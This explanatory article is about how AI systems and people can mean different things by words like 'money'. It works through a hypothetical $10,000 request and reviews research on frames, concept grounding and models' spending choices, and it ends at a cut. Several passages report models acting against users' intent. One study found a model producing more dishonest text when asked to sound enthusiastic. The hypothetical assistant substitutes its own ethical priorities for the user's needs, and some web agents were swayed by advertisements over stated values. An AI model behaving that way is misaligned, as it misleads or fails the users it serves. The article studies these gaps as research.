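# Conceptual misalignment: how an AI system and a person can mean different things by an everyday word such as "money"

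## What it means for an AI and a person to mean different things by a word

Conceptual misalignment occurs when two parties understand a word differently enough to change what they do in a shared task. The term comes from research on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Most work in that field concerns values, meaning which outcomes a system should favour and who gets to decide. Research on concepts studies the words people use to state those outcomes. Someone who asks for a "fair" timetable or a "sensible" use of savings relies on the system to apply the word to roughly the same cases as she would. People rely on one another in the same way, and they clear up most misunderstandings in conversation. A misunderstanding with an AI system can stay hidden for longer, because the system uses the word fluently whether or not it applies it as the speaker does.

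There is some direct evidence that such mismatches occur. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) tested two small language models, which are programs that produce text from patterns learned in a large body of writing. It compared how a style word changed each model's output with how people expect the word to change it. Asking Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, for "enthusiastic" text made its writing more dishonest than a plain version in 97% of trials. Far more capable models have since appeared, so the figure can't be assumed to hold for current systems. The method also detects a gap without showing which of several quite different causes produced it.

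### One request, two readings

In a hypothetical case, a woman types to an AI assistant: "I have $10,000, put it to good use." She is thinking of her roof, which will need replacing in eighteen months, so by "good use" she means a low-risk investment that preserves the money's purchasing power, earns some return and can be cashed in on time. The assistant instead ranks the options by their emissions and labour conditions, and proposes shares in a solar cooperative that she cannot sell for seven years. Her request fits both readings of "good use".

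Four terms help to describe what went wrong. A *concept* is what someone uses to decide which things a word covers and to draw inferences about them. The woman's concept of money includes banknotes and her bank balance, and she infers from it that a builder will accept either. A *frame* is the part of a concept that is active for a given task, meaning which attributes count, how much, and for what purpose. She may know that purchases cause emissions and still leave emissions out of her frame when she plans for the roof. A *construal* is the simplified picture of a situation that a person plans with, which may omit real features. Hers is a sum that must be saved by a certain date, and it omits the fact that the bank lends her deposit to others. An *ontology* is the set of things and properties an agent uses to describe the world. A budgeting program whose ontology contains only balances, dates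 and payees cannot represent a factory's working conditions, however much the program's owner cares about them.

### The parts of a frame

Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025), in *Alignment Games*, give the frame a formal definition. Their own example is a request to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old": a designer adds bright colours and cartoons, while the client wanted fewer words and bolder shapes. For a collaborator *k* working on a task, they write the frame as

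*F*ₖ = (*A*ₖ, *𝒱*ₖ, *v*ₖ, *R*ₖ, *C*ₖ, *O*ₖ, *W*ₖ, *CF*ₖ).

*A* is the set of attributes the collaborator treats as relevant. *𝒱* is the values each attribute could take, and *v* is the preferred ones. *R* is the relations among the elements, *C* the constraints on which combinations are allowed, *O* the aims, *W* the weight of each element, and *CF* the wider framing (the "conceptual field") that organises the rest. Conceptual misalignment between two collaborators is the list of differences between their components, Δ = (Δ_A, Δ_V, Δ_R, Δ_C, Δ_O, Δ_W, Δ_CF). The eight components yield seven differences because possible and preferred values share one entry.

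The $10,000 request can be worked through by hand, with invented entries.

| Component | The woman | The assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | purchasing power, return, risk, date of need | return, emissions per dollar, labour conditions per dollar |
| Values (for return) | at least the rate of inflation | anything above zero |
| Relations | a higher return brings a higher risk | a lower price often goes with worse labour conditions |
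| Constraints | cash free in 18 months, loss of no more than $500 | no supplier that uses forced labour |
| Aims | the most purchasing power on the date | the least harm per dollar |
| Weights (for return) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Wider framing | household saving | ethical investment |

All seven components differ. The two frames contain six attributes between them and share only one, the return. Values and weights can be compared only on an attribute that both parties represent, so Δ_V and Δ_W are based on the return alone.

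A long list of differences need not matter, though. Subramonyam and colleagues hold that collaborators need only "task-sufficient" alignment, which means their frames may differ as long as the joint work comes out the same. The definition has no rule for combining the components into one score, so this simplified example uses a weighted sum. Suppose the woman and the assistant consider only two attributes, cash on the date and harm avoided, with weight *w* on harm avoided and 1 − *w* on cash. A savings certificate scores 1.0 on cash and 0.4 on harm avoided, and the solar shares score 0.2 and 0.9. The certificate's total is then 1 − 0.6*w* and the shares' total is 0.2 + 0.7*w*, which are equal at *w* = 0.8/1.3, or about 0.62. If the woman's weight is 0.1 and the assistant's is 0.5, both choose the certificate despite the large difference. If their weights are 0.60 and 0.65, the woman chooses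 the certificate and the assistant chooses the shares.

Frames diverge easily because people build a new one for each task. According to Subramonyam and colleagues, who draw on cognitive science, a person notices some features of the situation, recalls memories related to them, reasons about what matters, and imagines how things might turn out. The woman has seen the damp patch on the ceiling and remembers the last builder's bill, while the assistant has only one sentence to work from. Frames differ even between people. Subramonyam and colleagues cite the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who found correlations of only 0.3 to 0.6 between individuals on which attributes were relevant to a concept, in an unusually homogeneous sample.

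The framework has two limits. An AI's frame describes the interpretation that the system's behaviour follows, and Subramonyam and colleagues do not claim that it mirrors anything inside the model. They also developed the framework and its repair moves from theory and from reinterpreting problems users had with three existing tools, and they concede that a conceptual gap may not have caused those problems.

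### Four causes that look alike

Because a frame includes aims and weights, the definition also covers two parties who understand each other perfectly but want different things, since they would differ in Δ_O or Δ_W. Subramonyam and colleagues distinguish value alignment from conceptual alignment by scope. They describe value alignment as shaping a system towards human preferences or societal values in general, and conceptual alignment as settling what a word such as "professional" or "important" means in the task at hand. This distinction leaves the boundary unclear when the word is itself evaluative, as "good" is in "good use". Asking why the frames differ is more helpful than sorting cases by scope, because the remedy depends on the reason.

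The proposal of solar shares could have any of four origins:

- **A different concept.** The assistant sorts outlays under "good use" by whether they do good in the world, so a roof fund hardly qualifies.
- **Different values over a shared concept.** The assistant identifies the savings certificate as what the woman would call a good use, and gives priority to emissions anyway.
- **A different belief about the facts.** The assistant works from an outdated data sheet on which holders can sell the shares at any time.
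- **An ambiguous request.** The sentence omits the roof and the date, and "use" can cover spending, saving or giving.

Three checks, done in order, will usually tell these apart, though they are only a working rule that nobody has validated. The first is to give both parties the same information about the shares, including the seven-year lock-in. If the assistant now proposes the certificate, the problem was a false belief. The second is to add "I need it for a roof in eighteen months" to the request. If that is enough, the request was unclear, and a careful human adviser might have misunderstood it too. A few fresh requests are also useful here, because an assistant that needs the same correction every time has a more lasting problem than one badly worded sentence. If the assistant still proposes the shares after both changes, the third check is to have it predict which of a dozen ways of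 spending money the woman would call a good use (such as a new boiler, a gift to a nephew, an early mortgage payment or the solar shares) and compare its predictions with her own answers. Wrong predictions suggest that the assistant has a different concept, while correct predictions followed by a recommendation that goes against them suggest that it has different values.

In the case as first described, the checks identify only a problem with wording. The woman never mentioned a roof, and until she does, there is no reason to attribute a deeper problem to the assistant.

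The check on facts can mislead, because a dispute over facts that continues after both sides have the same evidence may be conceptual. For example, young children shown the same quantity of juice in a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one say the tall glass contains more, even when they have watched the pouring. They have the same evidence as an adult but lack the adult's concept of volume. The prediction check can also fail, because two different rules can give the same answer for twelve outlays but differ on the thirteenth.

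A request can be unclear because the speaker leaves out something she expects the listener to supply, uses a word with several senses, or leaves a threshold open. Subramonyam and colleagues illustrate an open threshold with the price of lunch. One person thinks a reasonable lunch costs between $8 and $12, while another accepts anything from $5 to $30. The researchers add that ethical commitments such as sustainability often limit what a person finds acceptable without the person mentioning them. An assistant would fail its user if it ignored such an unspoken limit or invented one.

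### Why money is a hard case

Textbooks define money as a medium of exchange, a unit of account and a store of value. Each function draws attention to different attributes. Someone who thinks of money as a store of value will ask what it will buy in eighteen months. Someone who thinks of it as a medium of exchange is more likely to consider the goods on the other side of each payment, and so the people and factories that produced them. Using money as a unit of account makes it possible to state "emissions per dollar". The woman and the assistant can agree on the whole definition and still build the two frames in the table.

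Examining money itself does not settle the matter either. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, the philosopher John Searle contrasts a pocket knife, which cuts because of its physical structure, with a twenty-euro note, which works only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. He calls this a status function and gives its general form as "X counts as Y in context C", as when a piece of paper counts as money in an economy. Most money has no paper form and exists as bank records on computer disks. In the exchange *The Construction of Social Reality*, Searle's critic Barry Smith objected that a blip on a disk represents money but is not itself money, since nobody can buy anything with the blip. Searle's paper accommodates this objection by treating the bank's record as a representation. *Reflections on the Ontology of Money* (Mäki, 2021) goes further, arguing that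 Searle's account may illuminate particular currencies but does not explain money as an institution, which depends on a larger institutional structure and not on shared beliefs about money alone. On either view, the arrangements that make something money do not determine what counts as a good use of it.

People add their own meanings to money. In *The Social Meaning of Money* (1994), the sociologist Viviana Zelizer argues that people constantly earmark it, setting sums apart according to where they came from and what they are for. Classical social theorists such as Georg Simmel held that money erases such distinctions, because every piece is exchangeable for every other. Zelizer describes American working-class housewives who kept the mortgage money and the entertainment money in separate tins. In Oslo in the 1980s, many women who worked as prostitutes budgeted their welfare payments carefully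 for rent and bills, but quickly spent their other earnings on drugs, alcohol and clothes. A boy in a Philadelphia gang in the 1950s told a social worker that the money from the gang's robberies was "bad money", so he gave his church none of it, only the quarter he had from his mother.

Such habits also appear in ordinary households. Morduch (2017), in *Economics and the Social Meaning of Money*, notes that economists usually assume a dollar is a dollar however a household came by it, but the US Financial Diaries, a study of low- and moderate-income households at ten American sites, found that households often earmarked money. Zelizer, in *Twenty Years After The Social Meaning of Money*, regrets having used the label "special monies" because it suggested that ordinary market money has no social meaning. If the woman's $10,000 came from an inheritance or a compensation payment, its origin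 may determine how she thinks it should be used, but neither column of the table includes origin.

People think some things should not be exchanged for money at all. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a choice between money and something people hold sacred a "taboo trade-off". Many people who are asked to price a human organ, for instance, object to the question instead of naming a figure. A system that represents every good by its price would wrongly treat that refusal as a very high price.

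An assistant that thinks about money as an ethical investor does is therefore misaligned only with users who think about it differently. Many people want to know how their money affects the climate and the workers at the far end of a supply chain. An assistant that offered such a person the best savings rate would be as misaligned with her as the imagined assistant is with the woman and her roof.

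### Whether concepts come before values

Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can even attempt to align their values. Their leading example is a conversation about "motion" between an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist. Aristotelian physics aims to explain changes of quality, so a leaf turning brown counts as motion, while Newtonian physics explains the mechanics of projectiles. Neither physicist can assess the other's claims by the standards of his own theory. Rane and colleagues add that the two might also disagree about which scientific questions are worth pursuing, so their different concepts would lead to different goals.

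One image classifier learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. A system that relied on this classifier to follow a rule to protect wolves would protect snowfields instead. The same problem arises with the $10,000. If the assistant is told to put the woman's wishes above everything else, but takes her wish to be the least harm per dollar, the instruction requires it to choose the solar shares.

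It is also hard to establish that two parties share a concept. Rane and colleagues discuss a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word might mean a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life or an undetached part of a rabbit, and all the evidence fits each of these. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers the partial answer that a speaker need only pass on a small seed, which grows into the intended concept if the listener shares enough of the speaker's world. This helps more with rabbits and avocados than with money, whose uses depend on rent days, family obligations and other experience that an AI system knows mainly from text.

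Rane and colleagues argue for the ordering in a position paper, using examples rather than an experiment (Rane and others tested a narrower version with a formal model published in 2023). They ask that AI systems communicate with people as well as people communicate with each other, which is a matter of degree. Demanding identical concepts would be too strong. As they point out, one person may picture a red, sweet apple and another a green, tart one, yet the two can talk about apples without trouble, and people often lack a common notion of love or democracy.

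The claim that concept alignment comes before value alignment is harder to defend. According to Subramonyam and colleagues, a person's goals and values help determine which features she notices, and so which attributes enter her frame. An investor who cares about the climate looks up a fund's emissions, while someone who doesn't care may never learn that the figure exists. If values shape concepts in this way, nobody can finish aligning concepts before turning to values. The defensible part of the claim is that an AI system and a person can share a value and still mean different things by a word.

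## How language models learn abstract concepts, and how far they match ours

The language models behind most current AI assistants learn nearly all of their concepts from text, without experiences such as paying a bill. Psychologists have several tests for what a word means to a person, and researchers now give the same tests to language models. On abstract words, they find a consistent difference between models and people, though its size depends heavily on which human benchmark they use.

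### From text to concept

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. After "she fell behind on her mortgage, and the bank", it should give "sent" a higher probability than "sang". For each token in the text, the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the actual token and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable.

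A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector. Tokens that occur in similar contexts help to predict similar continuations, so training tends to push their vectors together. For example, "debt" and "loan" both occur near "repay", "interest" and "owe", so their vectors end up close to each other. The model then adjusts each vector to fit its sentence, which separates the interest on a loan from an interest in birds. The model's concept of debt consists of the distinctions and inferences these learned relations let it make, rather than a definition someone gave it.

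People also learn from the words that surround a word. *Facilitatory Effects of Multi-Word Units in Lexical Processing and Word Learning* describes work by McDonald and Shillcock, who counted the words that appear just before and after a target word and found that people take longer to recognise words that occur only in rather specific surroundings. Unlike a text-only model, a person can also learn from sources other than the surrounding words.

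Developers then train the model on human examples and judgements. In instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers to requests. In preference training, it learns to produce the kinds of answers that raters chose over alternatives. Both steps can change which associations appear in the model's answers without teaching it many new ones. Suppose a model was trained on household-budgeting forums and ethical-investment reports, and can describe a "good use" of money as either source would. If raters tended to prefer answers that mention emissions, the model would mention emissions more often to all users, including someone saving for a roof.

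### Words with nothing to point at

*Grounding* is the tie between a word's meaning and experience, such as perception, feeling and social life. A photograph can't show debt in general the way it can show a cat, but someone who has been in debt may connect the word with a letter printed in red, a tight stomach, and an awkward dinner with the brother who lent her the money. A model trained on text learns from descriptions of such experiences.

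Psychologists disagree about whether abstract concepts depend on more than words. Allan Paivio proposed that people store concrete concepts as both images and words, but abstract concepts as words only. If he was right, a model that learns from text alone should be at less of a disadvantage with "debt" than with "cat". Theories of grounded cognition hold that abstract concepts also draw on perception, action and emotion.

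Harpaintner, Trumpp and Kiefer (2018), in *The Semantic Content of Abstract Concepts*, asked 60 volunteers at Ulm University to write down the properties, situations or associations that came to mind for abstract German nouns. Ten people responded to each of 296 words. Two coders sorted the answers by type. For "sympathy", for example, "hug" counted as sensorimotor (something sensed or done with the body), "friends" as social, "joy" as an internal state, and "sun" as a verbal association. On average, 34% of the properties were sensorimotor, 33% were internal states, 26% were verbal associations and 8% were social.

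People mention a good deal of experience when they explain abstract words, although Harpaintner and colleagues acknowledge that a listing study can't formally decide between the theories. Individual words varied widely around the averages, with the sensorimotor share ranging from 0% to 92%. People listed mostly verbal associations for "theory" and "dignity", and mostly feelings and other internal states for "argument" and "nightmare".

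### Asking models for the same lists

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, gave this task to 21 language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They used the German study's English translations, removing duplicates and an example to leave 293 words. Each model listed four properties for each word, and repeated this ten times. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, sorted the answers into the same four categories.

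The researchers then compared each model's profiles with the human ones. If a quarter of a model's properties for "sympathy" are internal states, its internal-state score for that word is 0.25. They calculated the correlation between the model's and the human internal-state scores across all 293 words, did the same for the other three categories, and averaged the four correlations. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

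The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a correlation of 0.37. The estimated human ceiling, the correlation expected between two separate groups of people, was 0.97. All the models produced more verbal associations and fewer internal states than people did. Their totals for sensorimotor and social properties were closer to the human range, but they often attached those properties to different words than people did. The models also resembled one another much more than they resembled people, which is relevant to whether very different learners converge on shared concepts.

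Larger models did not do better. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, scored 0.37, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that more text and larger models probably won't close the gap. Their prediction is based on one set of models, and the experiment did not vary the training method.

A second experiment used 236 abstract English words from a 2024 study by Kelly and colleagues, half of them emotion words. This time, participants had to give five clues that would let a partner guess the word, without listing mere associations. The best models reached about 0.33 according to the main text, or 0.36 according to the full results, against a human ceiling of 0.91. The first experiment had compared German-speaking volunteers with models working in English, and its instructions had invited loose associations. A similar gap appeared in the second experiment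 without either feature, so they are less likely to explain it.

Using a model to sort the answers does not seem to explain the gap either. When the researchers re-coded three leading models' answers by hand, the average correlation changed by only 0.014.

Chlapanis and colleagues' claim that the gap is specific to abstract words is less clear. On 119 concrete words from the same English study, the models scored between 0.29 and 0.53, better than on abstract words but far below the human ceiling of at least 0.92. This suggests that part of the gap comes from how the models approach a listing task.

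None of this is direct evidence about money. Chlapanis and colleagues do not publish a word list or report results for "money", "debt" or "wealth". "Debt" and "wealth" would fit the German study's criterion of a noun with no clearly perceivable referent, but "money" is borderline because people can hold coins and banknotes.

### Models recognise what they do not volunteer

A list shows what a participant chose to mention. *The semantic richness of abstract concepts*, which collected such lists, cautions against treating them as a direct record of what someone knows, because some parts of a concept are hard to put into words. *Clustering, hierarchical organization, and the topography of abstract and concrete nouns* adds that listing works better for concrete words than for abstract ones, which lack clear hierarchies such as animal, dog and collie. It describes an alternative in which people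 rate each word on dimensions the researchers chose in advance.

Chlapanis and colleagues also ran a test of that kind, in which their 21 models rated 751 English nouns on 14 dimensions, including colour, emotion, morality, social life and time. Each rating was a score from 1 to 7 for agreement with a sentence such as "I relate this word with human emotion." The best model's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.76 on average. The paper's main text gives the human ceiling as about 0.89, but its appendix calculates it as 0.78, which would put the best model almost level with people.

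Larger models did better here, mainly because they rated sensory qualities much better. The version of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored −0.09 on the sensory dimensions, while the version with 27 billion scored 0.70. The small models already scored fairly high on emotional and social content.

The models can therefore identify which words involve emotion or social life, even though they mention those things less often than people do, or for different words. In terms of concepts and frames, these attributes are part of the model's concept but are often missing from the frame it builds for a listing task. This is more hopeful than a missing concept would be, because a request can activate an attribute the system already represents. However, a questionnaire could show a good match between an assistant and its user even when the assistant's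 unprompted answers leave out what the user cares about.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for the same attributes inside two Gemma models. These are second networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, each of which responds to a limited range of inputs. For most dimensions, the best-matching feature correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. The researchers then steered the smaller model by holding chosen features at a high level while it repeated the German listing task. Steering a social feature raised the share of social properties by 14.7%, and steering an emotion feature raised the share of internal states by 9.4%. The increase was about 5% for sensory and motor features.

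Steering, which forces a feature to stay active, shows that these features affect what the model writes, but Chlapanis and colleagues regard it only as a check on their method. It overrides the model's ordinary behaviour and doesn't make its choice of properties more like a person's. The features were also imprecise. One that tracked sensory ratings responded mainly to food, and one that tracked social ratings responded to family relations.

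### How well would one person do?

The 0.97 ceiling compares two groups of people, and averaging over a group removes much of what is peculiar to its members. A single person would not reach 0.97, so the gap between 0.37 and 0.97 overstates how far models are from an individual person.

The published ceiling makes it possible to estimate how well she would do. If the lists of two individuals have a correlation of ρ, then the averages of two groups of *n* people should have a correlation of

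*R* = *n*ρ / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Chlapanis and colleagues also use. In the English experiment, *R* is 0.909 and *n* is about 30, which gives ρ ≈ 0.25. The expected correlation between one person and the average of a separate group is √(ρ*R*), or about 0.48. The best model's correlation of 0.33 to 0.36 is lower, but much closer to 0.48 than to 0.91.

| Task | Best model | Two groups of people | One person and a group (calculated) |
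|---|---|---|---|
| Listing, 236 English words | 0.33 to 0.36 | 0.91 | about 0.48 |
| Listing, 293 words from the German study | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.88 or 0.44 (see below) |
| Rating, 751 nouns | 0.76 | 0.78 or 0.89 | about 0.3 to 0.5 |

Chlapanis and colleagues do not report the figures in the last column, which are rough because the formula was applied to averages across several categories. The figures also favor the models, because each model's score is based on ten runs, which smooths out random variation, while each person answered only once. Using a single run per model would probably widen the gap in the listing tasks.

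The German ceiling also seems too high. Only ten people responded to each word, so a group correlation of 0.97 implies a correlation of 0.79 between individuals. That is three times the English figure, and it seems like too much agreement among people who each wrote down three or four properties. The researchers had every participant's answers for the English words, so they could repeatedly split the group in half and measure how well the halves agreed. They had only averages and standard deviations for the German words, and estimated the ceiling from those. The two methods gave nearly identical results on the English data, so the estimation method may not be at fault, and the cause of the high figure is unclear. If individuals in the German study agreed only as much as those in the English one, the group ceiling would be 0.77 and a single person would score about 0.44.

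For an assistant that serves one user, the comparison is with her list alone. In the English data, another person's list would have a correlation of about 0.25 with hers, and the best model's list about 0.19. Both correlations are low partly because five clues are a very small sample of what anyone associates with a word, so 0.25 does not mean that two people share only a quarter of a concept.

The shortage of internal states appears in the raw shares for all the models, so it does not depend on any ceiling. Noise in the human data is also unlikely to explain the models' resemblance to one another, because with groups as consistent as the English ones, it would lower a correlation with people by only about 5%. The evidence therefore supports a shared bias among models, but not the claim that any two people are nearly three times as alike as a model and a person.

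### Comparing relations between words

Listing and rating tests examine one word at a time. Other tests compare the pattern of similarities among words in a model with the pattern in people. This avoids having to match the individual numbers in a model's vectors with anything in a person's head, which nobody can do because those numbers have no agreed meaning.

Take the words "money", "savings" and "pollution", with invented similarity scores between 0 and 1 for the woman with the roof and her assistant.

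| Pair | The woman | The assistant |
|---|---|---|
| money and savings | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| money and pollution | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| savings and pollution | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The woman's scores average 0.4 and differ from that average by 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. The assistant's scores average 0.5 and differ from that by 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3. Multiplying the differences pair by pair and adding the results gives 0.05. Dividing this by √(0.38 × 0.14), where 0.38 and 0.14 are the sums of each party's squared differences, gives a correlation of 0.22. Correlation depends on the pattern of the scores and not on their general level. If the assistant's score for money and pollution fell from 0.7 to 0.1, the correlation would therefore rise to almost 1, even though the assistant would still rate money and savings as less alike than she does.

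Comparing tables of similarities in this way is called representational similarity analysis. People can supply their scores by judging how similar the words are. For a model's vectors, researchers often use the cosine of the angle between them, so the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96. Procrustes analysis compares two maps. It would place each party's three words at the corners of a triangle, then turn, resize and slide one triangle to fit the other as closely as possible. The remaining distance between matching corners measures the disagreement. A third measure, centred kernel alignment, also compares whole sets of vectors, ignoring how each set is rotated.

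Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, used all three measures, which largely agreed. The researchers asked 77 open models which of two things was more similar to a third, using 128 concrete objects such as a lion, a banjo and a car. They used each model's answers to about 35,000 such questions to build a map of its concepts, then compared it with a map derived from 4.7 million judgements by more than 12,000 people.

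Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of a human-like map, even after the researchers accounted for size and other features of the models. The result also held for 213 emotion words. In the few model families that publish their intermediate versions, alignment also tended to rise after training on sample answers and on preferences. Training on problems with checkable answers had less effect.

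This finding need not conflict with the poor listing scores of well-trained assistants, because a similarity question supplies the items to compare, whereas a listing task leaves the model to choose what is worth mentioning. Instruction tuning may also raise alignment scores partly by making models better at answering in the form requested. Those scores correlated at 0.68 with a benchmark of instruction-following. Studdiford and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational, and they would need to train otherwise identical models to establish the cause.

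General ability did not reliably predict alignment. Some open models with much lower benchmark scores than GPT-5.4 matched people better. Models trained on both images and text were no better aligned than text-only models, and did worse once the researchers accounted for other differences, but the study included few models trained on images.

Similarity scores also do not measure how much detail a person or model keeps. Shani and colleagues, in *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), treat concepts as a trade-off between compression and meaning. A person who hears about a large brown Labrador barking loudly near a playground may remember only "big scary dog near kids", losing the breed but keeping what matters for deciding how to act. A person and a model could agree that money resembles savings more than it resembles pollution, yet discard different details of a purchase. Shani and colleagues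 describe their measures as a proxy that does not capture every aspect of human abstraction or reasoning. A high similarity score likewise does not guarantee that a model will apply a concept correctly in a new case.

### Movement and colour

One would most expect a text-trained model to fall short on concepts that draw on bodily experience. Xu, Peng and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 that language models without grounding recover the non-sensorimotor features of human concepts but not the sensorimotor ones. Chlapanis and colleagues summarise the study as finding that models' ratings agreed strongly with people's on non-sensorimotor dimensions and more weakly on sensory and motor ones.

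The newer ratings complicate that conclusion. The strongest models scored above 0.8 on the sensory dimensions, so text evidently contains enough description for a large model to learn which words people connect with colour or taste. Movement remained difficult, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.88 on the sensory dimensions but only 0.12 on the motor one. Model size made little consistent difference to motor scores, although these come from a single dimension, which measures how far a word relates to self-motion.

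A study of colour words made a fairer comparison between models and people. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) asked 325 people to match words from a list of 100 to colours on a party game's 480-colour board. They then tested 162 models that match images with text, a different kind of system from the language models in the listing study. An answer failed if it fell outside the range of colours that people typically chose for the word. The researchers applied the same rule to each person by comparing their answer with everyone else's.

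For subjective words such as "rage", individual people failed 19% of the time. The average failure rates of the six model families ranged from 13% to 31%, and two families did at least as well as a single person. These results are milder than the catastrophic collapse on abstract concepts that Alabau-Bosque and colleagues describe. In the largest family, the failure rate rose from 22% for foods to 26% for subjective words, while the human rate rose from 11% to 19%, so the gap narrowed from 11 percentage points to 7. On a stricter test that compared each model's five best colours with the whole spread of human answers, every family did much worse on both foods and subjective words.

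Some of the models' errors suggest a missing association more than a different one. People chose red for "rage", while the models' most frequent answer was a greyish blue. The models gave the same blue for "apple", and many of them also gave it for nonsense words. A model can give a wrong answer because it has no colour association for the word, so a single mismatch is weak evidence that it has a different concept. Human choices also depended on shared culture. Spanish speakers mostly picked yellow for "tractor", apparently because of a popular song about a yellow tractor.

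### How often people share a concept

An assistant whose concepts perfectly matched the average person's would still differ from many individuals. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured how much people's concepts vary by asking 1,799 Americans about ten animals and ten politicians. Each participant compared one of these with pairs of the others, deciding for instance whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Participants answered each question twice, and their two answers matched 88% of the time.

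The researchers used a statistical model to group participants who seemed to share a concept. The model adds a group only when the answers justify it, allowing for the fact that people can be inconsistent when they answer the same question again. With about 100 people per word, it found between 5 and 13 concepts for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. The chance that two randomly chosen people shared a concept was about 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians.

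A second experiment with a different method produced similar numbers. A thousand people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues point out that part of that disagreement may be about the word "graceful" rather than about seals.

People whose concepts differ in this sense can still talk to each other about seals. The groups reflect measurable differences in similarity judgements or features, many of which would never affect a shared task, so they do not in themselves count as conceptual misalignment. The tests used only a few items and a fairly uniform group of participants, and the researchers expect broader tests to find more variation. Concepts of politicians varied more than concepts of animals, which suggests that words and phrases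 tied to people's commitments, such as "a good use of money", may also vary more. This is an extrapolation, because the researchers did not test money.

Participants were largely unaware of this variation. For most questions, they guessed that about two-thirds of others would agree with them, whatever the true proportion, and most believed they were in the majority even when almost nobody shared their answer. A user who expects such agreement has little reason to explain what she means by an everyday word. The assistant learned the word from the writing of people who use it in many different ways, so it may not be able to tell from a short request how she uses it.

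## How AI systems treat money

There is no direct evidence that an AI system judges money by its environmental or ethical impact when the user has raised neither. The assistant that answered a request about $10,000 with solar shares is hypothetical. Several studies examine similar behavior, but in nearly all of them the researchers raised the subject themselves, by asking about the environment or listing an ethical feature among the options. The results are also hard to interpret because an odd answer about money can come from a different concept of money, different values, a manner of speaking learned in training, or incompetence. Most of the studies were not designed to distinguish between these causes.

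### Everyday purchases

*Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. The study used 30 everyday tasks, four of which involved spending. The researchers gave all 30 to six language models and to 100 paid volunteers in the United States, without telling either group which values to apply. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and each did every task 100 times.

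| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the most eco-friendly of four flights, at a higher price | 28% | about 50% for Llama 3.1 and Claude, 0% to 17% for the other four |
| Buy a fruit basket for $50 at a farmers' market when a chain store charges $45 | 76% | 100% for Claude, 5% or less for the other five |
| Buy a battery for $15.00 from a shop that keeps customer data private when another charges $12.50 | 70% | 100% for all six |
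| Add a tip to a restaurant bill (average tip) | 19.1% | from 9.0% for GPT-3.5 to 18.9% for Gemini |

Each model seems to have had separate leanings for different kinds of purchase, rather than one ethical frame that it applied to all of them. Gemini never chose the greenest flight but always paid for privacy. Five models almost never paid 11% more at the farmers' market, yet all of them paid 20% more for privacy, so a general reluctance to spend can't explain the farmers' market result. The flight task also supplied the emissions figures, and a model that used them might never have looked for them on its own.

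Some of the results look like incompetence. When Arunasalam and colleagues changed the order of the options, all six models changed their choices substantially, although no order brought those choices into line with people's. A settled value would not depend on which option came first. The models may also have tipped too little because they failed to apply local customs. They tipped slightly more when told that the restaurant was in the United States, but still less than the usual 20%. When told it was in Japan, where tipping can give offence, they tipped only a little less.

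The human figures have a weakness too. The volunteers were not spending their own money and could probably guess that many of the tasks had an ethical side, so they may have chosen the farmers' market more often than they would in real life.

*The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested four web agents, which are models that operate websites for a user, on 14 tasks such as shopping and booking flights. When the instructions mentioned no values, the agents leaned towards frugality and conformity and took the shortest path to finishing the task. Naming a value in the instructions changed which filters the agents used and what they chose, but discount badges and advertisements frequently overrode that value. An agent that takes the first discounted item may be saving its user money or saving steps, and the purchase doesn't show which. In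 both cases, its default is nearly the opposite of the solar-share assistant's.

### Advice on saving and investing

Financial advice is a better comparison for the woman and her roof, because people ask for it in their own words. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 American adults each write three messages to an AI adviser, one describing their finances, one asking about spending and one asking about investing. The researchers adapted these messages to the circumstances of simulated people, sent them to GPT-5.2, and worked out what would happen to someone who followed the advice for life.

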